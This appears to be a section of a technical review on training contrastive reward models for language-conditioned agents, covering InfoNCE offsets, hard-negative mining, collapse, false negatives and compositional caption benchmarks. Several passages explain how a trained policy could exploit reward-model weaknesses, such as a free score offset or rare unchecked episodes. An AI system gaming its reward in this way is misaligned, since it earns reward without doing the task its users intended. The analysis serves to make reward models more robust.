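| Generator's output | Best scorer's output for true descriptions | Lowest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| always the reversal | 1 | 0 |
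| the reversal half the time, otherwise true descriptions (60:40) | 2/3 | 0.95 |
| only true descriptions (60:40) | 1/2 | 1.39 |

The generator does best by copying what people write. The scorer then gives a score of one half to every description that people or the generator produce, so the score carries no information about them. The reversal no longer appears in training, so the loss does not constrain its score. Similarly, with InfoNCE, the scorer can only guess which of N true descriptions is the recorded one, and its loss is log N.

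The proof assumes that the scorer has unlimited capacity and is trained to its optimum at every step. Real networks satisfy neither condition, but the problem does not depend on unlimited capacity. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that a mixture of finitely many generators can come close to the same equilibrium, with the discriminator again outputting one half. Language models may reach this equilibrium quickly because they can already write good paraphrases, while an image generator has to learn to make realistic pictures.

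Imitation learning has run into the same difficulty. In GAIL, a discriminator learns to separate an expert's behaviour from the agent's, and its output serves as the agent's reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the optimal discriminator ends up giving 0.5 to every state and action, so it can't be reused as a reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that GAIL's reward also depends on how the training environment behaves, so policies fail when the environment changes. Losing the reward signal is acceptable in GAIL, because its purpose is to produce a trained agent, but a hardened reward model has to remain useful for training new policies.

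A validity check changes the equilibrium. Robinson and colleagues analysed a game in which the adversary can only choose negatives from a different class than the anchor. They showed that their sampling rule approaches this adversary's best strategy as β grows, provided the rule excludes false negatives. The best embedding maps all members of a class to one point and places the classes as far apart as possible. With three equally common goals on a circle, the points lie 120° apart. Each episode then has a cosine of 1 with its own goal and −0.5 with the other two, so the reversal is as far away as an unrelated goal.

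That result assumes that every item belongs to exactly one class, but descriptions overlap. "Move the green ball" is true of both the green-ball episode and one where the ball ends up beside the blue key. Spreading the goals as far apart as possible could also remove useful partial credit. If a near miss scores no better than an irrelevant action, the policy has little indication that it is getting closer.

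Real checks also accept some true descriptions. Suppose a check rejects 95% of the true descriptions in the invented example and accepts all the false ones. At β = 30, the check reduces the share of false negatives from 69% to 10%, but at β = 60 the share is 69% even with the check.

A generator trained to find the highest-scoring descriptions behaves like a sampler with a very large β, so it will tend to concentrate on descriptions that the check misses. A check's accuracy on ordinary descriptions can therefore overstate its accuracy on the generator's output. *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* penalises its generator for producing known true pairs, but a lookup alone can't recognise a paraphrase that isn't recorded.

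### An offset that the policy can exploit

Even a perfect check would leave the weakness mentioned earlier, that InfoNCE over descriptions depends only on the gaps between an episode's scores. Let b(e) be any number that depends on the episode e but not on the description. Adding it to every score multiplies each term of the softmax by the same factor, which then cancels:

exp(s₁ + b) / Σ exp(s_j + b) = exp(s₁) / Σ exp(s_j)

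The loss therefore cannot determine b. The table shows how b affects the reward in three possible episodes for a policy told to put the green ball next to the red key, with τ = 1.

| Episode | Score for the goal (the reward) | Score for the reversal | Softmax share of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| moves the ball to the key, b = 0 | 2 | 0 | 88% |
| moves the ball to the key, b = 5 | 7 | 5 | 88% |
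| moves the key to the ball, b = 5 | 5 | 7 | 12% |

The first two episodes have the same loss, but the second gets 5 points more reward. The third is worse, because the model correctly gives the reversal 88% of the softmax and still gives the policy a reward of 5 for it, compared with 2 for doing the task in the first episode. More contrasting descriptions would not help, because the model scores them all against the same episode and b raises every score.

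This invariance is well known in other settings. *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) proves that such a softmax loss can recover the correct label probabilities even though it leaves a separate constant undetermined for each input. This was an advantage there, because the constant cancels when scores are converted to probabilities. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gives the best InfoNCE score as log p(y|x) + c(y), where c can be any function of y. Here y corresponds to the episode and x to the description.

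Making the negatives harder does not remove the extra term. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) selects negatives y using additional information x′, which makes them more similar to the true match. The best score becomes

log [p(y | x′, x) / p(y | x′)] + c(x, x′)

The first part now measures a finer distinction, but c is still arbitrary.

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses future states as goals instead of sentences, and its free term c(s, a) depends on the agent's state and action. The paper points out that the action with the highest score therefore may not be the one most likely to reach the goal. It adds a small penalty to the loss to make c depend less on the action. *ViSA* (2026), a similar method, also notes the arbitrary term in the optimal InfoNCE score.

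Another option is to remove the offset when computing the reward. *Contrastive Difference Predictive Coding* (2023) notes that sampled negatives make it possible to estimate c from the optimal scores. For a language reward, this would mean scoring the episode against many other descriptions and subtracting the level those scores share. Baumli and colleagues did something similar by using the goal's softmax probability, which is 88% in both of the first two rows. Subtraction removes only that shared level, so it would not have corrected Robometer's confusion about drawers.

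### What limits the offset

Most of the reward models described so far use cosine similarity, which cannot exceed 1, so the offset is bounded but not eliminated. Suppose the goal's vector is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the reversal's is (0.8, −0.6, 0). Both have length 1 and the same first coordinate, which might represent "a ball and a key are in view".

An episode at (0, 0.2, 0.98) has similarities of 0.12 and −0.12, and another at (0.9, 0.2, 0.39) has similarities of 0.84 and 0.60. The gap is 0.24 in both cases, so the InfoNCE loss is the same, but the reward rises from 0.12 to 0.84. A policy can collect this extra reward by making the ball and key easier to see.

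Contrasting episodes as well as descriptions gives the loss some control over b. For a fixed goal, the softmax then compares the correct episode, the first in the table, which scores 2, with the third, which scores 5. The correct episode gets only 5% of the softmax and the loss is 3.05, so training strongly pushes down the third episode's offset. Adding a constant to one description's score for every episode doesn't change this second softmax. It also doesn't change which behaviour scores highest, so it is harmless to a policy whose goal stays fixed. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) uses a symmetrised version of InfoNCE for its agents.

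A generated false description of the green-ball episode can serve as a negative when the softmax compares descriptions, but it can be the fixed goal in a softmax over episodes only if the data also contain an episode in which it is true. To use the reversed description this way, someone would have to record or simulate an agent carrying the red key to the green ball.

The logistic loss penalises the offset directly. With t = 1 and b = 0 in its formula, scores of 2 for the match and 0 for the mismatch give a total loss of 0.82. Adding 5 to both scores raises the loss to 5.01, almost all of it from the mismatch.

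Ma and Collins show that this control has a drawback. The logistic loss reliably recovers the right probabilities only if the model can produce scores that are already normalised for every input, which is demanding when there are many inputs. If the model is not flexible enough, fixing the offsets can distort the comparisons between descriptions. Poole and colleagues describe another loss with a unique best score, NWJ, but its estimates vary much more from sample to sample.

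These constraints apply only to episodes that appear in training. The theorem by Ma and Collins assumes that every possible input has a positive probability of appearing in the data, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that their discriminator need not be defined for anything that neither the data nor the generator produces. If only one training episode in a million resembles an odd manoeuvre, raising its scores from 2 and 0 to 7 and 5 adds about 0.000004 to the average logistic loss. If no episode resembles it, the loss doesn't change, and the scores depend on how the network generalises.

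Policy training searches for behaviour with a high score, so it can find such episodes even when they are extremely rare in the data.

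## Experiments on collapse and false negatives in metric learning and retrieval

Researchers in face recognition and text search have trained on hard negatives for more than a decade, so their experiments test the predictions from the loss functions. Face recognition is a form of metric learning, which trains an encoder to place similar items close together. Hard negatives usually helped, but in some experiments the encoder gave every item nearly the same embedding, and in others many of the negatives turned out to be correct matches.

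### Collapse in face recognition

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn a photograph of a face into an embedding of 128 numbers. They used the triplet loss, which compares an anchor photograph with a positive, showing the same person, and a negative, showing someone else. With d as the squared distance between two embeddings,

loss = max(0, d(anchor, positive) − d(anchor, negative) + margin)

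The margin was 0.2, so the loss is zero once the negative is at least 0.2 farther from the anchor than the positive is. Many triplets already meet this condition and contribute nothing to training, so Schroff and colleagues searched each batch for harder ones. However, they found that choosing the nearest negatives could make the network collapse early in training, mapping every face to the same point.

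They avoided this with semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive but still within the margin. Suppose the positive is at a squared distance of 0.5:

| Squared distance to the negative | Type of negative | Loss | Loss after full collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | hard | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | semi-hard | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | easy | 0 | 0.2 |

After full collapse, all distances are zero, so the loss equals the margin. Collapse therefore lowers the loss on every hard negative and raises it on every semi-hard one. A network that trains only on hard negatives can reduce its loss by mapping every face to the same point.

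InfoNCE has the same weakness. A collapsed model gives each of N descriptions an equal share, so its loss is log N. If the reversal is the only negative in the green-ball example, the loss is 0.85, and collapse would lower it to log 2, or 0.69. Adding "go to the yellow key" as a second negative teaches the model little about the reversal, but the loss is then 0.89, and collapse would raise it to log 3, or 1.10.

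Schroff and colleagues avoided the hardest examples in the whole dataset partly because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate them. Among photos labelled as other people, the one that looks most like the anchor may show the same person under the wrong name.

A drawback of semi-hard selection for reward models is that it leaves out the descriptions the model currently gets wrong. Converted to squared distances, the green-ball similarities are 1.32 for the true description, 1.26 for the reversal and 1.80 for the yellow-key instruction. Only negatives between 1.32 and 1.52 would count as semi-hard, so the rule would skip the reversal as too hard and the yellow-key instruction as too easy.

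### Why the hardest negatives sometimes work

*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) reports training on the hardest negatives without collapse. The task was to recognise the same pedestrian in images from different cameras. Each batch for the larger network contained 18 people with four images each. Hermans et al. compared every image with the least similar image of the same person and the most similar image of anyone else in the batch. The resulting networks outperformed most published methods by a large margin.

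Hermans and colleagues point out that the hardest example among 72 images is only moderately hard relative to the whole dataset. They also used ordinary distance because squared distance had seemed more prone to collapse in early experiments, although they did not compare the two side by side. This may be because squared distance hardly pushes apart points that have nearly merged. For two points 0.01 apart, the gradient of the squared distance is 0.02, while that of the ordinary distance is 1.

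Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with cosine similarity in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the anchor's vector from the negative's vector. If the two vectors almost coincide, this mostly shortens the negative's vector, and rescaling it to length 1 undoes the change. Only the part of the update perpendicular to the negative's vector survives, and its size is proportional to the sine of the angle between the two vectors. This leaves 87% of the update at a cosine of 0.5 and 14% at 0.99.

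The other problem they identified is entanglement. Training changes the network's weights and not individual arrows, so images with similar embeddings tend to move together. Pulling the anchor towards the positive can drag a nearby negative along with it. Let S⁺ be the anchor's similarity to the positive and S⁻ its similarity to the negative. Xuan and colleagues model the total change in S⁻ as

total change in S⁻ = ΔS⁻ + p · S⁺ · S⁻ · ΔS⁺

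where ΔS⁺ and ΔS⁻ are the changes that would occur if each arrow moved independently, and p sets the strength of the entanglement. Suppose S⁺ is 0.8 and S⁻ is 0.95, and that a training step would by itself raise S⁺ by 0.072 and lower S⁻ by 0.0195. With p = 0.5, the total change in S⁻ is −0.0195 + 0.5 × 0.76 × 0.072, or about +0.008. The step was supposed to push the negative away, but it brings it closer.

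Their remedy changes the loss only when the negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. In that case, training pushes the negative away and does not pull the positive closer. The table shows the percentage of test images for which the top search result was correct, using either this loss with the hardest negatives or an ordinary loss with semi-hard ones.

| Dataset | Semi-hard negatives | Hardest negatives, modified loss |
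|---|---|---|
| hotel rooms | 18.8 | 29.2 |
| cars | 67.9 | 73.4 |
| birds | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| online products | 81.0 | 81.9 |
| clothes | 90.6 | 90.9 |

Training on the hardest negatives with an ordinary loss caused collapse on the hotel, car and bird datasets. The modified loss prevented the collapse and helped most on the hotel dataset, where many hard triplets remained late in training. Xuan and colleagues also noticed that semi-hard training left many of the original errors uncorrected because it never selected them.

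For a reward model, the worst entanglement would probably be between two descriptions. "Put the green ball next to the red key" and its reversal contain the same words and pass through the same text encoder, so pulling one towards the episode is likely to pull the other too. The modified loss would remove that pull, but pushing the reversal away could also push the true description away. The image experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

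### Batch size and the number of dimensions

Xuan and colleagues explain why hard negatives can cause collapse, but not why Hermans and colleagues avoided it. Xu, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* that whether collapse occurs depends on the batch size relative to the embedding dimension.

They define a successful arrangement as one in which no item is closer to a member of another class than to any member of its own. They then prove that, with a margin of zero, training on the hardest triplets is equivalent, up to constant factors, to moving toward the nearest successful arrangement. Putting every item at the same point meets this definition because every distance is zero.

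If red and blue dots are scattered at random over a sheet of paper, separating them by colour means moving many of them a long way. Squeezing them all into a small clump may take less movement. In a toy example with 20 points in two dimensions, the nearest successful arrangement was a much smaller cluster. More dimensions make it easier to separate the colours without squeezing the dots together, so Xu and colleagues expect collapse when a batch has far more items than the embedding has dimensions.

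This fits the earlier results. Both networks used 128-dimensional embeddings, but Hermans and colleagues had 72 images in a batch, while most FaceNet experiments used around 1,800. FaceNet also differed in using squared distance, so batch size may not fully explain the results. Xu and colleagues ran no training experiments that changed only the batch size.

The results from Xuan and colleagues are also compatible with the idea. On the three datasets where the hardest negatives caused collapse, batches had twice as many images as the reported embeddings had dimensions. On the two shopping datasets, the number of images equaled the number of dimensions. But the first three datasets also started with more hard triplets, which is how Xuan and colleagues explain the difference.

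Small batches would protect less against a trained generator. They keep negatives moderately hard only when the negatives come from the batch, and a generator can search far more descriptions than any batch contains.

### When harder negatives prevent collapse

Full collapse in a reward model would be easy to notice, because all behaviour would earn the same reward and the policy would learn nothing. Dimensional collapse is less obvious, because the model might still distinguish opening a drawer from standing still but lose the direction in its embedding that separates one drawer from another.

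Harder negatives can reduce collapse. Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Hard-Negative Sampling for Contrastive Learning*, trained image encoders on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They gave the embedding 99 dimensions, the minimum needed to place 100 class averages equally far apart. With random negatives, the averages varied along only a few directions. Jiang and colleagues then chose negatives with the exponential rule that Robinson and colleagues had used, where β sets the hardness. At β = 5 and β = 10, the averages spread out and classification accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher.

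That gain is far larger than the 3.6 points Robinson and colleagues reported on tinyImageNet, probably because the comparison model had partly collapsed. Without normalisation, which limits the length of each embedding, dimensional collapse occurred with both random and hard negatives. On an artificial dataset with three simple clusters, random negatives already led to the best arrangement when the labels were known, so harder ones could not improve it.

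In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues isolated the effect of false negatives. They took a model whose class averages were almost perfectly spaced and continued training it, once with negatives only from other classes and once with negatives from any class, so that some were false. The table shows how far the similarities between class averages were from the ideal after this training. The average error beforehand was 0.004.

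| β | Negatives from other classes only | Negatives from any class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.586 |

Even the hardest setting did no damage with correct labels, but it ruined a nearly perfect model without them. Class labels served as a perfect validity check here, so the result suggests that the accuracy of the check determines how hard the negatives can safely be.

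### A generator that learns which negatives are hard

The methods so far choose negatives from existing data. *Adversarial Contrastive Estimation* trains a generator to propose them, which makes it the closest relative of the description generator in the proposed loop. It was tested on word embeddings and on WordNet, a database that links words by relations such as "is a kind of". Given a word and a relation, the main model learns to score the correct second word above wrong ones. One round of training works as follows:

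1. Draw some negatives at random and others from the generator. The word-embedding experiments used five random negatives and one generated negative for each true pair.
2. Look up each generated pair in the training data. If it is a recorded true pair, exclude it from the main model's loss.
3. Update the main model to score true pairs above the remaining negatives.
4. Update the generator to favour negatives that gave the main model a high loss.

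Step 4 needs a special method because the generator picks whole words from a list. A word cannot change by a tiny amount, so there is no gradient to pass back from the main model's loss to the generator through the chosen word. The paper uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that tries a choice, observes its reward and adjusts the probability of making that choice again:

change in generator ∝ (loss on the sampled negative − loss on the most likely negative) × ∇ log g(sampled negative)

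Here g is the probability the generator assigns to a negative. Suppose the generator's most probable word produces a loss of 0.6 and a randomly sampled alternative produces a loss of 1.1. The difference is +0.5, so the update makes the alternative more likely. If the alternative's loss were 0.2, the update would make it less likely.

This procedure can lead to generator collapse. If the generator nearly always proposes the same few words, the main model learns to reject them, but the generator never samples anything else and so cannot discover better negatives. Training then falls back on the random negatives. To make collapse less likely, the paper adds a penalty when the generator's entropy H, a measure of how widely it spreads its choices, falls below a floor:

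penalty = max(0, log k − H)

A uniform distribution over k words has entropy log k, so the floor is 2.30 when k = 10. A generator that chooses evenly among four words has entropy 1.39, so its penalty is 0.92.

The lookup in step 2 also triggers the generator penalty described earlier. Without that penalty, the generator could keep proposing true pairs, which still produce high losses but are now ignored by the main model.

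On a standard WordNet test, generated negatives raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.527 to 0.792. This score averages 1 for a correct answer in first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on. The share of correct answers in the top ten hardly changed, at 94.7% with random negatives and 94.5% with generated ones. The main model could already place most correct answers in the top ten, and the generator helped it choose between close alternatives, which is what a reward model needs from contrasting descriptions.

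Ablations, which remove one component at a time, supported the entropy floor most clearly. Every version with a generator beat random negatives, and versions with the floor did much better than those without it. Removing the comparison with the most likely negative sped up early learning but slightly worsened the final result. Adding a step that trained the generator on random negatives lowered the score from 0.792 to 0.768. None of the reported ablations removed only the lookup, so its contribution is unknown.

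Generated negatives did not always help. Fine-tuning existing word embeddings with them made results on rare words slightly worse for two of the three embedding sizes, although it improved results on a test with more common words. A different scoring model, ComplEx, reached 0.941 on the WordNet test without this generator, so the choice of scoring model mattered at least as much as the choice of negatives.

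The method would also need changes before it could handle goal descriptions, because a generator of free-form sentences could satisfy an entropy floor by rewording one mistake many times. For example, "put the red key next to the green ball" and "place the red key beside the green ball" are different outputs, but they test the same error.

### Detecting false negatives in images

A lookup works only when the data list the true pairs. Huynh, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) had no such list in *Boosting Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning with False Negative Cancellation*. They trained on ImageNet photographs without the labels, treating two crops of one photograph as a match and crops of different photographs as mismatches, so two photographs of dogs became a negative pair.

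To find likely false negatives, they took eight additional crops of each anchor photograph and compared every negative with all of them. The extra crops help because a picture of one dog's face may not resemble a crop of another dog's fur but may closely resemble a crop of its face. They flagged the negatives most similar to any of the crops. By the end of training, about 40% of the flagged negatives belonged to the anchor's class, compared with 0.1% of negatives chosen at random.

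Huynh and colleagues tried dropping suspected false negatives from the loss (elimination) and treating them as additional matches (attraction). A simple classifier using the resulting embeddings was right on 66.4% of test images without either method, 67.4% with elimination and 68.2% with attraction. When they used the true labels to find false negatives, accuracy rose by 8.2 points, so much of the possible improvement depended on better detection.

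Attraction was more sensitive to mistakes than elimination. When Huynh and colleagues compared negatives only with the anchor, without the eight extra crops, false negatives were detected less reliably. Elimination still helped, but attraction did worse than ordinary training. For a reward model, wrongly eliminating a contrasting description wastes one training example, whereas wrongly treating it as a match would teach the model to reward failure.

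Even elimination could do more harm with generated descriptions than it did with photographs. Each anchor in the photograph experiments had 8,190 negatives, so discarding a few good ones made little difference. A generator might produce only five near misses for an episode, and a check that discards three by mistake would remove most of the useful training signal.

### Correct answers among the negatives in text search

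Researchers can count false negatives more directly in search systems. Many of these systems use a dual encoder, which embeds questions and passages separately, as CLIP does with images and captions. Researchers often find hard negatives by running the current model on a question and taking the highest-ranked passages that nobody has labelled as relevant.

Qu, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *RocketQA*, examined top-ranked passages without a relevance label in the MS MARCO dataset by hand and found that 70% were relevant. The dataset contained 8.8 million passages, but on average only 1.1 per question were labelled as relevant. The previous section's invented example reached a similar share only at its hardest setting, β = 30.

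Dozens of passages may answer a question such as how long cats live, but an annotator who has found one has little reason to search for the rest, which can then become false negatives. Goal descriptions have the same problem, since a dataset usually records only one or two of the many sentences that are true of an episode.

Qu and colleagues filtered the negatives with a cross-encoder, a network that reads the question and the passage together, and kept only the passages it confidently classified as irrelevant. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* that reading both texts together preserves details such as negation that are often lost when a model compresses each text into a single embedding. They also list false negatives as a frequent result of simple hard-negative mining.

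The filter in *RocketQA* also learned from similarly noisy data. Its negative examples were chosen at random from the top-ranked unlabelled passages, some of which were relevant. Qu and colleagues still report that filtering improved retrieval. An imperfect check can help, but it may share some mistakes with the model it protects if both learn from the same labels.

Another approach avoids the top of the ranking. The survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022) describes SimANS, which samples negatives ranked close to the labelled passage. These negatives are moderately similar to the question, and in experiments they were more informative and less likely to be false negatives. The method resembles semi-hard selection in face recognition and has the same disadvantage for a reward model: it tends to skip the false descriptions that the model rates most highly.

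More recently, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used a series of language-model prompts to identify hard negatives that were actually relevant, and relabelled them as correct answers. Two retrieval models trained on the corrected data scored 0.7 to 1.4 points higher on BEIR, a collection of search tests, and 1.7 to 1.8 points higher on AIR-Bench. Both use nDCG@10, which measures the quality of the first ten results on a scale from 0 to 100.

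These gains are modest, but they came from better labels alone. Relabelling, a form of attraction, worked here with a much stronger judge than Huynh and colleagues had. The choice of judge still mattered, because human annotators agreed far more often with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. *ARHN* (2026) continues this line of work with open-source language models.

If a cross-encoder or language model can check the descriptions so well, using it as the reward model might be simpler. Search engines cannot apply a cross-encoder to every passage, because it would have to reread millions of them for each question. A reward model usually scores an episode against one goal, so this obstacle is smaller. Hardening a faster model still makes sense if the checker is too slow to score millions of frames, or if it relies on information that will be missing later. For example, a simulator can supply exact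 object positions for training data, but a robot in a kitchen has only its cameras.

### Test scores without a policy

All of these experiments used test items that did not depend on the model. The passages in MS MARCO stayed the same when a retrieval model developed a weakness, whereas a policy trained against a reward model would learn to exploit such a weakness.

FaceNet was 99.63% accurate on a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, or about 37 mistakes in 10,000 pairs. A face-recognition system with this error rate fails only occasionally. But if a reward model had the same error rate and a policy could reliably reproduce just one of the mistakes, that mistake could come to dominate the policy's behaviour.

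Tests that rank descriptions for one episode also cannot detect the offset that InfoNCE leaves free, because it raises every description's score equally.

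## Image-text models trained on generated contrasting captions

Since 2022, researchers have fine-tuned CLIP on hundreds of thousands, and later millions, of captions altered to make them false. These experiments are the largest test so far of contrasting descriptions as training data. The fine-tuned models became much better at rejecting captions altered in the same way, but part of the improvement came from detecting signs of alteration in the text, which can be done without using the image.

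### NegCLIP and swapped words

CLIP can match photographs with captions fairly well while ignoring word order. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, shuffled all the words in the captions of COCO, a standard collection of photographs. CLIP still ranked a correct caption first for 34% of the photographs, down from 50% before the shuffling. The other captions in a training batch usually mention different objects, so CLIP seldom needs more than a list of words to pick out the right one.

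They then fine-tuned CLIP on harder batches, and called the result NegCLIP:

1. For each caption, swap two words or phrases of the same kind. "A horse eats grass while a zebra drinks water" might become "a zebra eats grass while a horse drinks water".
2. For each photograph, add one of its three closest matches in the dataset, along with that photograph's own true and false captions.
3. Compute CLIP's usual loss across texts and across images, but leave the false captions out of the second part, because no photograph matches them.

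Because of step 3, the false captions do not limit the part of a score that depends on the image alone (the offset described earlier), so only the added photographs can limit it.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built ARO, a test with more than 50,000 cases in which a model must pick the true caption over altered versions of it.

| Part of ARO | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| relations ("the grass is eating the horse") | 50% | 63% | 81% |
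| attributes ("the open cat and the crouched door") | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| word order, COCO | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| word order, Flickr30k | 20% | 59% | 91% |

Fine-tuning on the same photographs without the added negatives produced only about a quarter of the gain on relations. The gain varied greatly from one relation to another, though:

| Relation | CLIP | Fine-tuned without negatives | NegCLIP |
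|---|---|---|---|
| wearing | 47% | 88% | 99% |
| holding | 58% | 79% | 97% |
| on | 52% | 58% | 86% |
| to the left of | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| to the right of | 49% | 50% | 50% |
| behind | 56% | 34% | 29% |

A model can reject a caption that says a shirt is wearing a man without looking at the photograph. It does need the photograph to tell whether a cup is to the left or right of a plate, and NegCLIP's accuracy on those relations was still about chance. "Left" and "right" make up 15,482 of the 23,937 relation cases, so the 81% must be an average that counts every relation equally. If every case counted equally, NegCLIP would score below 68% even if it got all the other relations right.

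This is a problem for a reward model, because goals such as "put the cup to the left of the plate" usually still make sense when reversed.

### Spotting false captions without the image

*SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models could pick the correct caption without seeing the image. It used a grammar checker and Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and counted the caption each scored higher as its choice. On 9 of 10 existing tests, one of these text-only models beat all 17 versions of CLIP in the comparison. On the attribute part of ARO, Vera was right 83% of the time, compared with 71% for NegCLIP. Many false captions were nonsense, such as "Books the looking at people are", or odd, such as "Olives and grapes inside a plate".

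Hsieh and colleagues built their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, by asking ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible false captions. They compared each caption with its image by hand and removed false negatives, which are captions that are still true, as can happen when "child" is changed to "girl". Finally, they balanced the set so that neither text-only model could do better than chance. If the true caption was slightly more plausible in 30 pairs, and the false one was more plausible by the same amount in 10, they would keep 10 pairs of each kind. This left 7,512 pairs.

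They then fine-tuned CLIP with three kinds of rule-generated false captions and tested it on both rule-generated captions and SugarCrepe. Each cell below compares fine-tuning without false captions to fine-tuning with them.

| False captions in training | Accuracy on rule-made captions of the same kind | Accuracy on the nearest SugarCrepe category |
|---|---|---|
| replaced words | 77.1% → 94.5% | 84.8% → 88.3% |
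| swapped words | 68.8% → 94.5% | 70.8% → 76.2% |
| inserted negations | 61.2% → 99.5% | 85.6% → 85.8% |

The problem is clearest with negation. Every training caption with an inserted "no" or "not" was false, so the model could reject it based on that word alone. SugarCrepe has no negations, and the model hardly improved on its nearest category, captions with an added detail. For replaced and swapped words, the gains on SugarCrepe were about a fifth of those on rule-made captions. People scored about 99% on all three SugarCrepe categories.

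Even these smaller gains may be overstated. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 such benchmarks and found that SugarCrepe still contained clues to the correct answer in its text. A captioning model trained only on text, including COCO captions, scored 82.3% without the images, while CLIP scored 72.9% with them. One clue was length, because adding a false detail makes a caption longer. A language model that chose the more probable caption, usually the shorter one, was right in more than 90% of those cases.

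Filtering removed only the clues that the filter measured. The grammar checker that Hsieh and colleagues used to balance SugarCrepe scored 52.7% on it, close to guessing, but two other models from the same family scored about 68%, and a larger language model scored 79.5%. A plausibility filter in the proposed loop would probably have the same weakness. Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing true and false captions from the same source. For a reward model, this would mean having the generator write true descriptions as well as false ones.

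A text-only shortcut can lower the training loss without changing what a policy learns. In the green-ball example, the true description had a similarity of 0.34 and the reversal 0.37. Suppose the reward model learns to detect the reversal from its wording and lowers the reversal's score by 0.10 for every episode. The loss falls from 0.89 to 0.46, and the model now ranks the two descriptions correctly. But a policy told to put the green ball next to the red key is rewarded using only the true description's score, which hasn't changed for any behaviour, so if moving the key earned too much reward before, it still does.

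### True rewordings that score below false captions

Fine-tuned models can also reject captions that are true. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, give the scores that three models assigned to an image of brown grass:

| Caption | Original CLIP | Trained on hard negatives | Trained on hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
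| brown grass (true) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| blue grass (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| chestnut grass (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

For an image of brown grass, the original CLIP ranked "chestnut grass" first but wrongly ranked "blue grass" above "brown grass". Training with hard negatives corrected that error but moved "chestnut grass" to last place, even though it is a hard positive, meaning a reworded caption that is still true. The third model, whose training included hard positives, ranked both true captions above the false one.

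To find out how common this was, Kamath and colleagues took 56,191 images with their original captions and gave each image one false caption from an existing test and one hard positive, adding 112,382 captions. About half the hard positives replaced a word with a synonym, such as "grasping" for "holding". The others reordered the words without changing the meaning, as in "the open door and the crouched cat" for "the crouched cat and the open door".

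The usual test requires only the original caption to outscore the false one. The stricter test requires the hard positive to do so too.

| Model | Synonyms, usual test | Synonyms, strict test | Reordering, usual test | Reordering, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 61.6% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 49.6% |
| NegCLIP | 68.6% | 52.1% | 70.9% | 56.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 48.9% | 72.0% | 61.1% |
| people | 97% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

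DAC-LLM, the hard-negative model in the grass example, trained on false captions and on new captions from a language model.

Some drop in accuracy is inevitable because the strict test adds a condition, which lowers chance accuracy from 50% to 33%. CLIP's accuracy fell by 12.9 percentage points, averaged over the two kinds of rewording. The accuracy of seven models fine-tuned with hard negatives fell by an average of 24.4 points on synonyms and 12.5 on reordering, and the largest drop was DAC-LLM's 38.7 points on synonyms. Most of the fine-tuned models' additional loss compared with CLIP was therefore on synonyms.

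Hard negatives still helped overall. On the strict test, five of the seven models beat CLIP on synonyms and six beat it on reordering. But the usual test greatly exaggerated the improvement. DAC-LLM gained 26 points over CLIP on the usual synonym test and only 2 on the strict one.

Kamath and colleagues attribute the fall to the training data, in which every small edit made a caption false. A model could therefore succeed by giving a low score to any caption that looked edited. DAC-LLM's scores fit this explanation, averaging 0.160 for the original captions, 0.134 for the false ones and 0.131 for the synonyms.

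The effect on a policy depends on how the score is turned into a reward. If the reward is the score itself, a lower score for "chestnut grass" on every image is harmless. But if the reward depends on a fixed threshold, an agent might complete a task and receive no reward because of the word its user chose. DAC-LLM also gave original captions lower scores than CLIP did, so a threshold set for CLIP would be too high for DAC-LLM.

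Comparing the goal with alternatives, as Baumli and colleagues did, also makes the reward depend on the wording. With a softmax temperature of 0.01, "chestnut grass" gets a 71% share against "blue grass" under the original CLIP, but 29% after hard-negative training. A policy that had correctly produced brown grass would receive no reward at any threshold above 29%. The missing reward would matter most if nothing else made the agent explore.

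### Adding hard positives to training

Kamath and colleagues built their own fine-tuning data by having a language model reword each of 591,753 COCO captions without changing its meaning. They combined these reworded captions (hard positives) with the originals and one rule-generated false caption (a hard negative) for each. Compared with training on hard negatives alone, this raised strict accuracy from 55.7% to 58.0% on synonyms and from 60.5% to 61.1% on reordering. The share of synonym cases in which the false caption scored between the two true ones fell from 21.0% to 16.9%.

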